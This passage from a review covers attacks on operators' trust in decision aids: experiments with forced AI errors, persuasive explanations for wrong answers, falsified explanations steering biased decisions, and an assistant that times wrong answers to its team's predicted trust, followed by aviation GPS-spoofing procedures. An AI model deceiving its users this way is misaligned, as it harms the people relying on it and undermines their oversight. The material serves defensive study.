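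A change in response bias isn't necessarily a mistake. A credible warning means that tampering is more likely, so a sensible operator should reject more advice. Suppose following tampered advice is as bad as rejecting sound advice. For the operator with a d′ of 1, the best threshold is then 1.5 if about 27 per cent of the advice is tampered with and 0.5 if half of it is. If the proportion were 27 per cent without a warning and 50 per cent with one, the shift in the second row of the first table would be exactly right, even though the operator was no better at spotting tampering.

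The same shift would be a bad response to a vague warning about a rare attack. If 10 out of 1,000 recommendations have been tampered with, an operator who lowers the threshold from 1.5 to 0.5 catches about four more of them but rejects about 240 more sound ones. If the two errors are equally bad, an operator with this ability should follow nearly all the advice, with or without a warning. But if following a tampered recommendation is 100 times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the lower threshold is about right again, even though the operator will reject nearly a third of the sound advice.

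## Can an attacker aim at the operator's trust itself?

Forging one label changes one decision, but an attacker who changes how far operators trust the aid can affect every later decision, including those where the advice is untouched. The attacker can make operators reject a mostly sound aid, so that they lose its help, or keep them trusting an aid that gives corrupted advice.

An attacker needs operators to notice the aid's errors in order to make them reject it, but to overlook those errors in order to make them trust it wrongly. A few experiments since 2023 have tested both approaches on people, nearly all students or paid online workers.

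### Errors that turn people against a sound aid

Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, asked whether it matters which of an aid's answers an attacker makes wrong. They analysed results from 225 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who sorted photographs of birds into nine types. For each photograph, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final one. The AI was normally right 96 per cent of the time, but the researchers altered five of the first 16 photographs to make it err. They did not alter the last ten, and the AI got all of those right.

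In two of the four groups, the five errors fell on birds that people tend to feel sure about, while in the other two they fell at random. The researchers estimated how sure people would feel from the answers of an earlier group of 179, counting a photograph as easy if most of that group had given the same answer.

Participants who had seen the AI fail on easy birds agreed with it less often over the last ten photographs (p = 0.031). The AI was right about all ten, so every disagreement was a mistake.

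The evidence for this effect is suggestive at best, because only one of the three measures gave a positive result. The placement of the errors had a small effect on reliance, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation. The difference in stated trust was only marginal (p = 0.07). Switching to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it is arguably the clearest sign of following advice, and Lu and colleagues found no significant difference in how often people did this.

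The researchers also varied how wrong the AI looked. In some groups it named a random wrong type of bird, and in others it named the type least like the real one by the model's measure. This made no clear difference, perhaps because birds that are very different by that measure can look alike to a person.

The comparison may understate how much placement matters. Half of the first 16 photographs were easy, so even random placement would have put errors on two or three of those easy ones. A bigger limitation is that every participant saw an AI under attack, so the experiment can't show how much the errors reduced reliance compared with no attack.

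### Why the easy cases count for more

People who never learn whether an aid was right can only compare it with their own judgement. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that they judge it by the cases they feel sure about. Participants used a model to help predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. The first 20 cases were ones people usually feel sure about, and the model agreed with the majority view on 40, 70 or 100 per cent of them, depending on the group. Participants never learned how accurate the model was. The level of agreement significantly affected how much they relied on it in the next ten cases.

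People treat human advisers in a similar way. In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, participants who got no feedback reported more trust in advisers who agreed with them, whether or not those advisers were more accurate. Agreement still had some effect when participants got feedback.

This habit is sensible when errors are accidental, because a disagreement on an easy case is much stronger evidence that the aid is wrong. Suppose an aid is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and its errors are unrelated to the operator's. If the operator is right 95 per cent of the time on easy cases, there is about a 68 per cent chance that the aid is the one that is wrong when they disagree. On harder cases, where the operator is right only 60 per cent of the time, that chance is about 14 per cent.

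An attacker can exploit the habit of judging an AI by easy cases by making those cases unrepresentative. In the bird experiment, someone who judged the AI only by the eight easy photographs could have seen it fail on about five of them and put its accuracy below 40 per cent. Over all 16 photographs, it was right about 11 times. The failures came from changes to individual photographs, so they were no guide to how the AI would handle the rest. Without such changes, a machine that fails at easy tasks probably fails at hard ones too.

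The same habit can create false trust. In some of the speed-dating cases, most people were confident but wrong, so a model that made the same mistakes could gain their trust. An operator's confident judgement is a useful test of an aid only if the operator is usually right when confident.

In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told participants the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50 or 80 per cent. Participants then based their reliance mainly on this figure, and the level of agreement no longer mattered much. An accuracy figure might therefore weaken an attack on easy cases, provided whoever compiles it knows the right answers. The figure would also include the errors the attacker caused, so operators would still underrate the aid on cases the attacker had left alone.

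### When exposure helps the attacker

Lu and colleagues also simulated an attacker who gains each time a person rejects the AI's advice and takes a penalty for each attack, partly to reflect the risk of exposure. Treating exposure as a penalty is reasonable for an attacker who wants to keep access, but exposure can help an attacker who wants operators to abandon the aid.

In Sobel's model of the false friend, an enemy loses all credibility once a lie is discovered. An attacker who has tampered with someone else's aid has no credibility to lose, because it is the aid that the operators trusted. If they learn of the attack, their loss of trust in the aid can do more damage than the corrupted advice did.

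Suppose an attacker corrupts 10 recommendations out of 1,000 and lets the operators find out. If the news cut acceptance of sound advice by 40 percentage points, as Daly's briefing did at low workload, the operators would reject about 400 more of the 990 sound recommendations. Daly only described an attack, so an attacker might get a similar result just by making a believable claim to have carried one out.

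The harm from abandoning an aid depends on how well operators perform without it. If they are right 60 per cent of the time alone and the aid is right 95 per cent, abandoning it adds 35 errors to every 100 decisions. If they are better than the aid, abandoning it does no harm. An air-defence crew that can't identify aircraft by eye is much closer to the first case, and a pilot landing in clear weather is closer to the second.

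Exposure also has drawbacks for the attacker, because defenders can close the way in and may find out who was responsible. If they can establish which part of the aid was affected, operators can keep using the rest, as eight pilots did when they stopped using the false glideslope but kept using the localiser. An attacker who wants operators to reject the aid gains most when nobody can establish how far the tampering went.

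Whoever discovers an attack then has to decide whether to announce it. A vague announcement may lead operators to reject sound advice, which is what the attacker wanted, but silence leaves them following corrupted advice. The bird experiment doesn't help with that decision, because it tested the effect of the errors but not the effect of learning that somebody had caused them.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

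False trust may be easier to maintain when an aid's answers come with supporting explanations. Language models often provide these, and an attacker may be able to change the explanation without changing the answer.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied 205 people from a US university and Mechanical Turk. Each participant saw 40 multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to law, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. A language model instructed to be persuasive wrote the explanations, using the same range of styles for right and wrong answers. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for each rating.

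| Main reason for the rating | Share of ratings of wrong answers | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The explanation | 65% | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 20% | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Trust or distrust of AI | 14% | 4.03 | 3.98 |

When participants relied on the explanation, they trusted wrong answers almost exactly as much as right ones. This is the study's main finding, but it covers only about two-thirds of the ratings, and participants themselves chose which row each rating belonged in. Someone who recognised a wrong answer would probably credit their own knowledge, which would keep that rating out of the first row. Across all ratings, participants trusted right answers about 0.37 points more than wrong ones, a small but statistically clear difference.

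Even so, participants trusted this AI far too much. It was wrong three-quarters of the time, yet they rated their trust in its wrong answers at about 4.4 on average, slightly above the middle of the scale.

People did better on easy questions, where wrong answers scored 3.69 and right ones 4.98. On hard questions, wrong answers scored about 0.2 points higher than right ones. Wrong answers also scored higher in biology and medicine (5.10 versus 4.76) and in business. People were better at telling right from wrong in mathematics, history and law. The most persuasive explanations tended to resemble expert writing, with a neutral tone and citations or statistics. Flattery and sympathy generally worked less well.

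Fan and colleagues describe people with high initial trust in AI as among the most vulnerable, because they rated wrong answers 4.61 on average. But the same people rated right answers 5.78, and this gap between right and wrong answers was the widest of any trust group. In signal detection terms, they were more willing to accept advice in general but also good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Whether that makes them more vulnerable depends on how much of the advice is corrupt.

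The experiment can't show how much the explanations added, because no group saw wrong answers without an explanation. It also measured only stated trust, because participants never had to answer the questions themselves.

Fan and colleagues regard their estimates as a lower bound for more complex settings, where people may face time pressure and richer displays. But an operator with an independent check, and time to use it, might do considerably better than the study's participants. The survey warned participants whenever they left the page, and the researchers excluded nine who did so more than five times. This kept people's attention on the task but also discouraged them from looking anything up.

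### Changing the reasons and leaving the advice alone

An attacker can also manipulate an AI's explanations to change what people decide. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested this with online workers on four tasks: judging whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was politically biased, and whether a text was toxic. The AI gave a recommendation and showed how much each piece of information contributed to it.

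For some participants, the researchers falsified the explanations to push decisions against a particular group, such as women in the income task or Black defendants in the reoffending task. They chose the changes using a statistical model of how earlier participants had responded to explanations, and left the recommendations unchanged.

The researchers measured unfairness by comparing groups on false positives (for example, wrongly predicting that someone will reoffend) and on false negatives. In three tasks, the falsified explanations made decisions significantly less fair on one of these measures than two standard kinds of explanation did. In the toxicity task, the effect was marginally significant. No task showed a clear effect on both measures, so the attack worked less uniformly than the number of affected tasks suggests.

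Participants rated the falsified explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the standard ones. This suggests that they noticed nothing odd, though they might have noticed the manipulation if someone had told them to look for it.

Li and Yin then used the same method to steer people towards answers that were more likely to be right. Accuracy improved in three of the four tasks, and participants again saw nothing unusual in the explanations. People's impressions of an explanation therefore didn't show whether it was designed to help or mislead them. This is a problem for operators who use an aid's stated reasons to check its advice, because an attacker who has changed the advice may also be able to supply the reasons.

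### An assistant that tracks its team's trust

*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) tested an adversary that adapted as it went along. Seventy-five students, in teams of three, played 25 rounds of trivia with an AI assistant. In each round, the players answered individually, saw the assistant's answer and discussed the question. They then divided points among themselves and the assistant according to whom they believed. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right, and everyone learned the correct answer.

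For the first ten rounds the assistant answered honestly and was right 75 per cent of the time. For the last 15 it tried to lower the team's score, using predictions of how far the players would believe it to decide when to give a wrong answer. One version made these predictions with a model of trust from psychology, and the other with a model the researchers had fitted to data from the game.

The version built from data significantly lowered scores (p < 0.01). The psychological version had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). Teams learned to distrust the assistant and gave its answers fewer points as the rounds went on, but by then they had already lost points because of it. They also did not clearly shift their trust towards their best player.

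It is hard to say how much the attack gained from tracking the players' trust, because no team played with an assistant that gave just as many wrong answers at random. Such an assistant would also have lowered the scores. The difference between the two versions (p < 0.05) suggests that predicting people well helps an attacker, but the groups had only 12 and 13 teams.

The researchers also gave records of the games to several language models from around the start of 2025 and asked them to divide the points. The models did about as well as the students, and the attack lowered their scores too. Much stronger models now exist, so this result is only weak evidence about whether a current model could protect a team.

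Musaffar and colleagues think their attack would be largely ineffective outside the laboratory. It depends on quick, accurate feedback about who was right, which real work seldom provides. But without that feedback, a team would also find it harder to discover that its assistant was misleading it. Real attackers would not have to build the assistant themselves. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) lists data poisoning and prompt injection among the ways to make a language-model assistant work against its users.

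### Should security tests include the operator?

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) counted the few human-centred studies of adversarial examples to support a wider argument in *Human Factors Reshape Adversarial Analysis in Human-AI Decision-Making Systems*. They maintain that an attack can fool the model and still fail, because a person may overrule the result. Testing the model alone can therefore overstate the danger. It can also understate the danger, because people who have lost trust may later override correct advice.

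They describe a feedback loop that limits some attacks. Conspicuous errors reduce trust, so people stop following the aid and the attacker can no longer influence them through it. In their simulation, damage peaked when the attacker targeted two tasks out of ten.

The experiments on people support the basic argument well. In Li and Yin's study, the recommendations never changed, so a security test of the recommendations alone would have found nothing wrong. In the bird experiment, the number of forced errors stayed the same, but people may have reacted differently depending on where the errors fell. Measuring the model's accuracy would not reveal either effect.

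The evidence for the particular loop is much weaker, because the simulated people followed rules the researchers wrote. They used the AI whenever a trust score was above 0.7 and otherwise decided for themselves. Real operators don't always behave like this. The airline pilots kept obeying collision warnings they had largely stopped believing.

The main simulation also assumed that people were right 90 per cent of the time and the AI 80 per cent. With those figures, people do better once they stop using the AI, so an attack that makes them reject it appears to have failed. If an operator depends on the aid, the same rejection could be a success for the attacker. Fan and colleagues varied both accuracies and found that less accurate people made the system much more vulnerable. But their score counts all wrong decisions together, and a defender would need to know which were caused by false advice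 and which by losing good advice.

They also warn that overly defensive interfaces can make people needlessly sceptical. A security test that counted only the corrupted advice people accepted would not detect this problem, and would give the best score to an interface that made people reject all advice.

### From paid online tasks to real operations

The four experiments gave their attackers different advantages.

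| Study | People | Length | What the attacker knew or controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 225 online workers | 26 photographs | The whole model, its training data and an estimate of which cases people found easy |
| Li and Yin | 310 online workers who saw hostile explanations | 15 cases | The displayed explanations and records of earlier users' decisions |
| Musaffar and colleagues | 75 students | 25 rounds | The assistant's answers and a record of who had been right |
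| Fan and colleagues | 205 students and online workers | 40 questions | The style of the explanations |

Lu and colleagues' result partly depends on the attacker having full knowledge of the model, which is a generous assumption. Li and Yin's attacker needed no access to the model, which makes that attack more plausible in one respect, but did need records of how people respond to the aid. An attacker could use logs of when operators accept or override advice for the same purpose, so these logs are worth protecting even when they contain nothing secret about the model.

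The stakes in these experiments were low. The bird experiment paid $1.20, and Li and Yin paid the same plus a $1 bonus for accuracy above 85 per cent. Higher stakes could change behaviour in either direction. Fan and colleagues' review of earlier work suggests that people inspect advice more closely when mistakes are costly and there is time, but may skip checking in urgent work even when the risk is high. Air defence is urgent, while reading a scan usually leaves more time.

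All the sessions were short, and the attacks were frequent. An aid that is wrong in 5 cases out of 16, or 30 out of 40, would soon be withdrawn from service. We can therefore learn little from the experiments about an attacker who corrupts one answer in several thousand. Lu and colleagues measured reliance in the same session as the errors, so nobody knows whether the drop in reliance would have lasted until the next day. An operator with years of good experience with an aid might keep trusting it after five errors, even if someone who first used it ten minutes earlier would not.

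Professional knowledge probably helps against false trust. In the explanation study, people who relied on their own knowledge separated right answers from wrong ones much better than those who relied on the explanation. But professional knowledge didn't help the radiologists who accepted forged tumours, where the image itself was false.

Expertise might make an attack more effective when its goal is to get operators to reject an aid. Experts are sure of more cases than novices, so they can notice more of the aid's errors, and they have good reason to take each one seriously. An attacker could use this to make them reject an aid that is still reliable on the hard cases, where they need it most. This is a prediction from the bird and speed-dating experiments, which did not test it on trained operators.

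## Which displays, procedures and training help operators use suspect advice well?

An organisation that suspects its decision aid has been manipulated can change what the aid displays, what operators must do before acting on its advice, or how they train. A good measure helps operators accept sound advice and reject corrupted advice, rather than accept more or less of all advice. It must also work when the attacker can alter the aid's own messages. Researchers have tested several displays on people, but nearly always with aids that made ordinary errors. Predicting how a display would perform under attack therefore mostly depends on working out what the attacker could access.

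### Confidence displays

Knowing an aid's overall accuracy doesn't help an operator decide which advice to reject. One remedy is to show the aid's confidence in each piece of advice. McGuirl and Sarter ran the classic experiment on this in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that detected ice on the aircraft and helped them deal with it. Half of the pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change as conditions changed. Pilots with the changing display had fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and they judged the aid's accuracy better.

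Nobody was interfering with that aid, so low confidence did indicate a hard case. An attacker who can force a label can often force the confidence figure too. The earlier air-defence aid labels 99 per cent of hostile aircraft and 0.1 per cent of friendly ones "hostile". Suppose it also reports high or low confidence, and an attacker forces the "hostile" label onto 1 per cent of contacts. The likelihood ratios below use invented shares for each confidence level.

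| Advice | Hostile aircraft that draw it | Friendly aircraft that draw it | Ratio with no attacker | Ratio if every forgery has high confidence | Ratio if half of them do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hostile", high confidence | 50% | 0.01% | 5,000 | 50 | 98 |
| "Hostile", low confidence | 49% | 0.09% | 544 | 544 | 83 |

With no attacker, high confidence makes the label about nine times stronger as evidence. If every forged label carries high confidence, a high-confidence label becomes weaker evidence than a low-confidence one, because all the low-confidence labels are genuine. Operators couldn't exploit this for long, since the attacker can vary the score. If half the forgeries carry high confidence and half carry low, both ratios are close to the 90 that the label would have with no score. The score still helps operators spot the aid's own mistakes, but it is almost useless for spotting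 forgeries.

Airliner navigation systems already do something similar by estimating how uncertain their own position is. EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) recommends that crews monitor this figure where spoofing is possible. OPSGROUP lists a sudden rise as one sign of spoofing, and it is worth acting on. A low figure is much weaker evidence that the position is correct. Murphy (2026), a Boeing engineer, warns in the presentation *GNSS RFI* that spoofing can produce misleading guidance with no alert to the crew. Some aircraft systems compare satellite data with other sensors, but Boeing designed those comparisons to catch failed signals, and nobody has quantified how well they catch false ones.

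Showing the separate sources side by side makes manipulation harder to hide. On some cockpit maps, the crew can see the GPS symbol drift away from the symbol for the inertial system, which tracks the aircraft's movement without outside signals. To hide the disagreement, an attacker would have to falsify both sources or the display itself. The crew can also see which two readings conflict, which they can't tell from a single confidence figure. But IFALPA notes that some aircraft give satellite data precedence over other sources even when the others are valid. In those aircraft the computed position can follow a false signal, so its agreement with GPS doesn't show that the signal is genuine.

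### Explanations that adapt to the operator's trust

Another approach is to change what the aid displays according to how much the operator trusts it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this on lay people answering science questions and on doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

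Doctors' trust in an AI affected how well they used its advice. When trust was high, they accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses that they had first disagreed with, compared with 8 per cent otherwise. When trust was low, they rejected 68 per cent of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

The researchers then tried to counteract both tendencies. When a participant's trust was 4 or lower, the AI added reasons to believe its answer. When trust was 9 or 10, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. They measured inappropriate reliance by adding the share of wrong advice that people accepted to the share of right advice they rejected.

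| Moment | What the AI added | Fall in inappropriate reliance | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Reasons for its answer | 9–38% | 10–19% |
| High trust | Reasons against its answer | 19–36% | 8–20% |

The ranges cover three set-ups, one with an overconfident AI. The total of both errors fell, so people were using the advice better rather than just accepting more or less of it. Always giving supporting reasons worked less well and made the doctors less accurate.

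These figures apply only to moments of low or high trust when the participant had first disagreed with the AI. Each group had only 20 doctors or 30 lay people. Participants who received supporting reasons also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, so the wait itself may have helped. In daily use, software would have to estimate the operator's trust without asking after every decision, and Srinivasan and Thomason could not do this accurately from people's behaviour alone.

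An attack could turn this display against the operator. When trust is low, the display adds reasons to believe the aid, which was reasonable when the simulated AI was right about two-thirds of the time. If trust has fallen because someone has corrupted the aid, those reasons push the operator back towards bad advice. Plausible reasons are also easy to produce, since a language model wrote them in the study for every possible answer, right or wrong. An attacker who could read the operator's trust ratings would not have to estimate trust, whereas the hostile assistant in the trivia experiment did.

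Forced pauses may resist manipulation better because they contain no message for an attacker to falsify. When participants with high trust had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the advice, they accepted wrong advice less often and became more accurate. A separate program could impose the wait, so that a compromised aid could not remove it. A message that the AI was "thinking", shown for 10 seconds before the advice, did not help people with low trust. A radiologist could wait 10 seconds, but a pilot has only a few seconds to start responding to a collision warning.

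### How the advice is worded

The wording of advice can also affect how readily people accept it. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants sorted security alerts with an AI tool that sometimes misled them. They were more likely to accept advice when it was worded assertively than when it was qualified. A run of high-confidence alerts made them accept advice more automatically. Participants who received a misleading recommendation early tended to keep checking and overriding the tool after it had become accurate.

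This is weak evidence. Malamas and Koutras give no number of participants and no statistical tests for these findings, and some participants were not professional analysts. They also report that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, so it is hard to see how only some people could have met an early error. The people who stayed sceptical may instead have been the ones who noticed the error.

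If the effect is real, an attacker who controls an aid's text can get operators to accept its advice simply by making it sound certain. Designers could make this harder by letting the model choose only a category and having separate software display a fixed phrase for it. A compromised model could still choose the wrong category, but it couldn't add wording to make that choice more persuasive.

### Judging first and checking elsewhere

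Operators can form their own judgement before they see the advice. An attacker who has corrupted only the model or its output can't affect that judgement, and operators can easily see when the advice disagrees with it. Many of the experiments on advice have used this order, including all of Srinivasan and Thomason's, because it lets researchers see who changed their mind. But an experiment in which everyone judges first can't show whether judging first improves decisions.

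Judging first has drawbacks too. It takes time, and people who have committed to an answer may be slower to accept a correction. Judging first helps only if the operator can judge reasonably well from the raw data. If the attacker has altered that data, as with the forged CT scans, the operator's first judgement may be wrong in the same way as the aid's.

A check against an independent source avoids that problem, but independent sources can be hard to identify. IFALPA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference and Signal Manipulation* (2026) warned that interference was affecting systems nobody had previously known to depend on satellites. Its list of affected systems includes receivers for the instrument landing system, although that system's guidance comes from radio transmitters on the ground. A crew that switches to the landing system because of a false GPS signal may therefore still be partly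 exposed to it. Murphy describes other radio navigation receivers as independent of GPS but open to attack themselves.

Air traffic controllers using radar can give the crew a good check on the aircraft's position. But aircraft also broadcast their own satellite-derived position, and a controller who relies on that broadcast may repeat the aircraft's error to the crew. OPSGROUP suggests carrying a handheld GPS unit and shielding its antenna from the horizon. If the handheld unit disagrees with the aircraft's receiver, that is a sign of spoofing, but the crew learns less if the two agree, because the same false signals may have reached both.

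IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) recommends confirming the aircraft's location with controllers before trying to find the fault, and the Aviation Administration of Kazakhstan's *Mitigation of Consequences of Failures in GPS / GNSS* (2026) repeats this advice. One reason for this order is that crews need a reliable position straight away, whatever the cause of the problem. Franklin's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026) points out that they may not know at first whether the problem lies in their own aircraft or affects the whole area. Under stress, they may also concentrate on the technical problem and lose track of where the aircraft is going.

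### Partial shutdown: the terrain warning

Current guidance for aircrews on GPS spoofing is the most detailed example of how to keep using part of a suspect system. Pilots, manufacturers and other experts contributed to OPSGROUP's version, but the manufacturer's and the airline's procedures take precedence over it. Under this guidance, crews begin preparing about 45 minutes, or 300 nautical miles, before they expect spoofing. They stop GPS from feeding the flight management computer, which steers the aircraft along its route, and set the aircraft clock to run on its own. Cutting off the computer's GPS input does not protect the terrain warning system, which has its own GPS feed.

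Crews therefore need separate rules for the GPS-based look-ahead alerts and for the basic alerts, which use the radio altimeter.

| Alert | What crews should do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead alert in cruise | Inhibit it if company procedure allows | False altitude data can trigger it, and terrain is far below |
| Look-ahead alert on approach | Agree on a response before descending | It may be false, but the ground is close |
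| Basic alert | Follow it without delay | Satellite spoofing does not affect it |

Inhibiting only the look-ahead function silences the alarms that are likely to be false and leaves the basic ones on, so crews retain more sound advice than they would by switching everything off. The eight simulator pilots who dropped the false glideslope and kept the localiser made a similar choice. Here, though, engineers and operators have worked out beforehand which functions to switch off, so crews don't have to do so during an attack.

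The boundary is right for only one kind of attacker. OPSGROUP can tell crews to follow the basic alerts because military spoofers falsify satellite signals. In the earlier simulator experiment, the attack falsified the radio altimeter, so the basic alarm was the false one. Crews facing that kind of attack would need a different rule, and no cockpit indication would show them which kind they faced.

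Turning off an aid on suspicion also lets an attacker influence which aids stay on. Anyone who can spoof GPS can make crews inhibit their look-ahead warnings. This does little harm in cruise, but a crew that forgot to turn the warnings back on would descend without them. OPSGROUP advises crews to set reminders to reverse every change, and to tie the reminders to a place on the route rather than a time, because spoofing can falsify the clock.

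The official rules are less specific. EASA warns that false "pull up" alerts have caused steep, uncoordinated climbs, but it refers crews to their manufacturers' instructions and gives no rule of its own on when to inhibit terrain alerts. *GNSS Interference on Airbus A/C* (Egorov and Favarel, 2024) describes an Airbus procedure that lists false terrain alerts as something to consider inside the affected area, though the details depend on the aircraft's equipment. Garmin's *Suspected Spoofing* (2026), which covers the company's own cockpit systems, leaves it to pilots to inhibit nuisance terrain alerts "if desired". An airline pilot quoted anonymously by ABC 17 News said crews sometimes have to use the terrain inhibit switch to silence alarms.

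Some measures reduce the harm from obeying a false alarm, so obeying is easier to justify. EASA has introduced a standard radio call, "GNSS PULL UP", for a crew that is climbing because of a terrain alert based on satellite data. Controllers can then warn nearby aircraft, so the crew still gets the protection of obeying the alert, with less risk of a mid-air collision.

### Fallback modes

Operators can drop suspect advice safely only if they have something else to use. EASA recommends that, before a flight into an affected area, airlines check that the backups for GPS are working and do not depend on it. The one exception is a flight to a place where the aircraft can be repaired. Airlines should also plan conventional procedures for the whole flight where possible, and allow fuel for longer approaches and holding. The extra fuel gives the crew time to check a warning they had to obey at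 once and then make a second approach.

Inertial navigation is a useful fallback because it needs no outside signal, but its errors grow over time, so it suits only outages of limited length. Ground beacons don't accumulate error this way, but spoofed regions often have few of them, and OPSGROUP warns that the nearest may be hundreds of miles away.

A ground-based system can also serve as a fallback for the warning itself. IATA recommends one that compares the pressure altitude reported by an aircraft's transponder with the minimum safe altitude for the area, and alerts the controller if the aircraft is too low. Pressure altitude does not come from satellites, but the system also needs the aircraft's position, so it is a fully independent check on spoofing only if that position comes from radar or another non-satellite source. The controller must also relay the warning to the pilot, which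 takes time.

### When to trust a system again

A system that has returned to normal may still be corrupted. Murphy presents data from 886 Boeing 777s and 787s, which made 305,510 flights between June 2024 and May 2025. GPS interference affected about 30 per cent of the flights, and 92 per cent of those recovered from all symptoms before landing. Roughly 7,200 flights landed with a symptom still present. Errors in the date or time were the most persistent, with a recovery rate of 77 per cent. These aircraft may fly through spoofed regions more than most, so the 30 per cent figure may not apply to airliners in general.

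A GPS receiver that seems to have recovered from spoofing can still hold false satellite data that causes errors later, so OPSGROUP sets conditions for using GPS again. The crew should be sure that the aircraft has left the spoofed area and should see normal readings for a period such as 10 minutes. The date and time should be right, the position and altitude consistent, and the ground speed plausible for the aircraft's airspeed. Even then, crews should avoid satellite-based approaches unless they are certain that everything is working normally. In most cases only a hard reset guarantees that the receiver is sound.

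After landing, the crew records the interference in the technical log so that engineers know to reset the receiver. IFALPA recommends a reset after every flight on which the crew suspected interference. Without the log entry, the next crew could take over a contaminated receiver with no reason to doubt it.

Ryan, in *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release*, reports similar advice for US pilots to use independent time references and prefer ground-based approaches after suspected spoofing. The common principle is to restore trust in stages, leaving the most dangerous uses until last. A receiver might be good enough to help with navigation in cruise but not to guide a landing in cloud.

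AI aids would need stricter rules for returning to use after a suspected attack. Ten minutes of normal readings is some evidence that a spoofer's signal has gone, because the signal has a limited range, but it is very little evidence that a model has no backdoor waiting for its trigger. Reloading a saved copy of the model removes any changes made since the copy was saved, but if someone poisoned the training data, the saved copy is corrupted too. Before restoring the aid, its owners would need to know how the attacker got in and have a copy that predates the intrusion.

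### Retraining the Patriot crews

After the 2003 shootdowns, the US Army changed how it trained Patriot crews. According to Hawley, the most important change was accepting that the system is not always right. Instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to the training and taught trainees how to query the system to confirm or reject its classifications. The Army also added more oversight of the decisions leading to an engagement.

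This training has the right aim because it gives operators a way to test a particular classification, rather than just telling them to be wary. But operators who query Patriot are still relying on Patriot for the answer. A query can expose a classification that fits the track data badly, which an ordinary software error might cause. If an attacker had falsified the track data, however, they could make the classification and the supporting evidence agree.

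Hawley thought the training was still too short in 2017. The Army had mostly added material to old courses without making them much longer, and crews still moved on before they became proficient. In operational tests of new software, incidents like those of 2003 kept occurring, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley's judgement rests on experience as an insider rather than on a comparison of crews with different training, but the test results support it. They suggest that crews had learned to recognise the errors of 2003 better than they had learned to question the system in general.

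### Should crews practise attacks in simulators?

Aviation bodies broadly favour training but differ in how firmly they recommend it. EASA wants pilots' recurrent ground training to cover jamming and spoofing. IATA suggests that airlines "consider" simulator sessions, and the Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *GNSS Signal Integrity* recommends simulator training, ground training or both. Neither EASA nor IATA cites an experiment showing that crews who had practised attacks handled a later one better than crews who had not.

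The indirect evidence on training is mixed. The pilots whose beacon was falsified near Munich did not think of a cyberattack when they tried to explain what they saw, and practice would at least make that explanation familiar. A single simulator session with false terrain alarms changed pilots' behaviour, but it taught them to disregard an alarm. Just-in-time training, combined with a warning, also led people checking records to flag more sound data along with the manipulated data.

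Training crews only on attacks could teach them to reject advice. A better session would mix false warnings with genuine ones and ordinary faults. Instructors would mark down a crew for dismissing a genuine warning as well as for obeying a false one. Most sessions should probably contain no attack, or crews will come to expect attacks far more often than they happen.

Hawley adds that simulators are worst at reproducing the extreme situations where human intervention matters most. Training can also include only the attacks its designers have imagined. Practising repeatedly against a few known attacks could become the kind of rote drill that the Army's own inquiry criticised, leaving crews unprepared for a different attack.

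### A worked case

The case below is a synthesis of the guidance and experiments described so far. Nobody has tested this sequence of questions as a procedure.

An airliner left spoofed airspace an hour ago, and its GPS readings have looked normal since. It is descending in cloud towards an airport among hills when the look-ahead terrain alarm sounds, but the basic terrain warning does not.

1. **What could the attacker reach?** False data may remain in the GPS receiver, and could affect the look-ahead function, the map and perhaps the flight management computer. The spoofing could not have changed the pressure altimeter, the radio altimeter or a controller's radar.
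2. **Which way would the error push?** It could push either way. A false position or altitude can trigger the alarm over safe ground, but a shifted map can also lead the aircraft towards a real hill. Suspecting the receiver is therefore a reason to doubt the map as well as the alarm.
3. **What independent evidence exists?** The pressure altimeter gives the aircraft's height, but the crew also needs its position to know how high the ground is. Radar or ground beacons could supply that. The silence of the basic warning is only weak reassurance, because the radio altimeter measures the ground below the aircraft and not the hill ahead.
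4. **What does each mistake cost?** Climbing away from a false alarm costs fuel and adds work for the crew. Ignoring a genuine one could kill everyone on board.
5. **How long is there?** The crew may have only seconds, too little time to get a position from the controller.
6. **What would restore trust?** A confirmed position would let the crew fly another approach using ground-based guidance. Trust in the look-ahead function itself should wait until engineers have reset the receiver.

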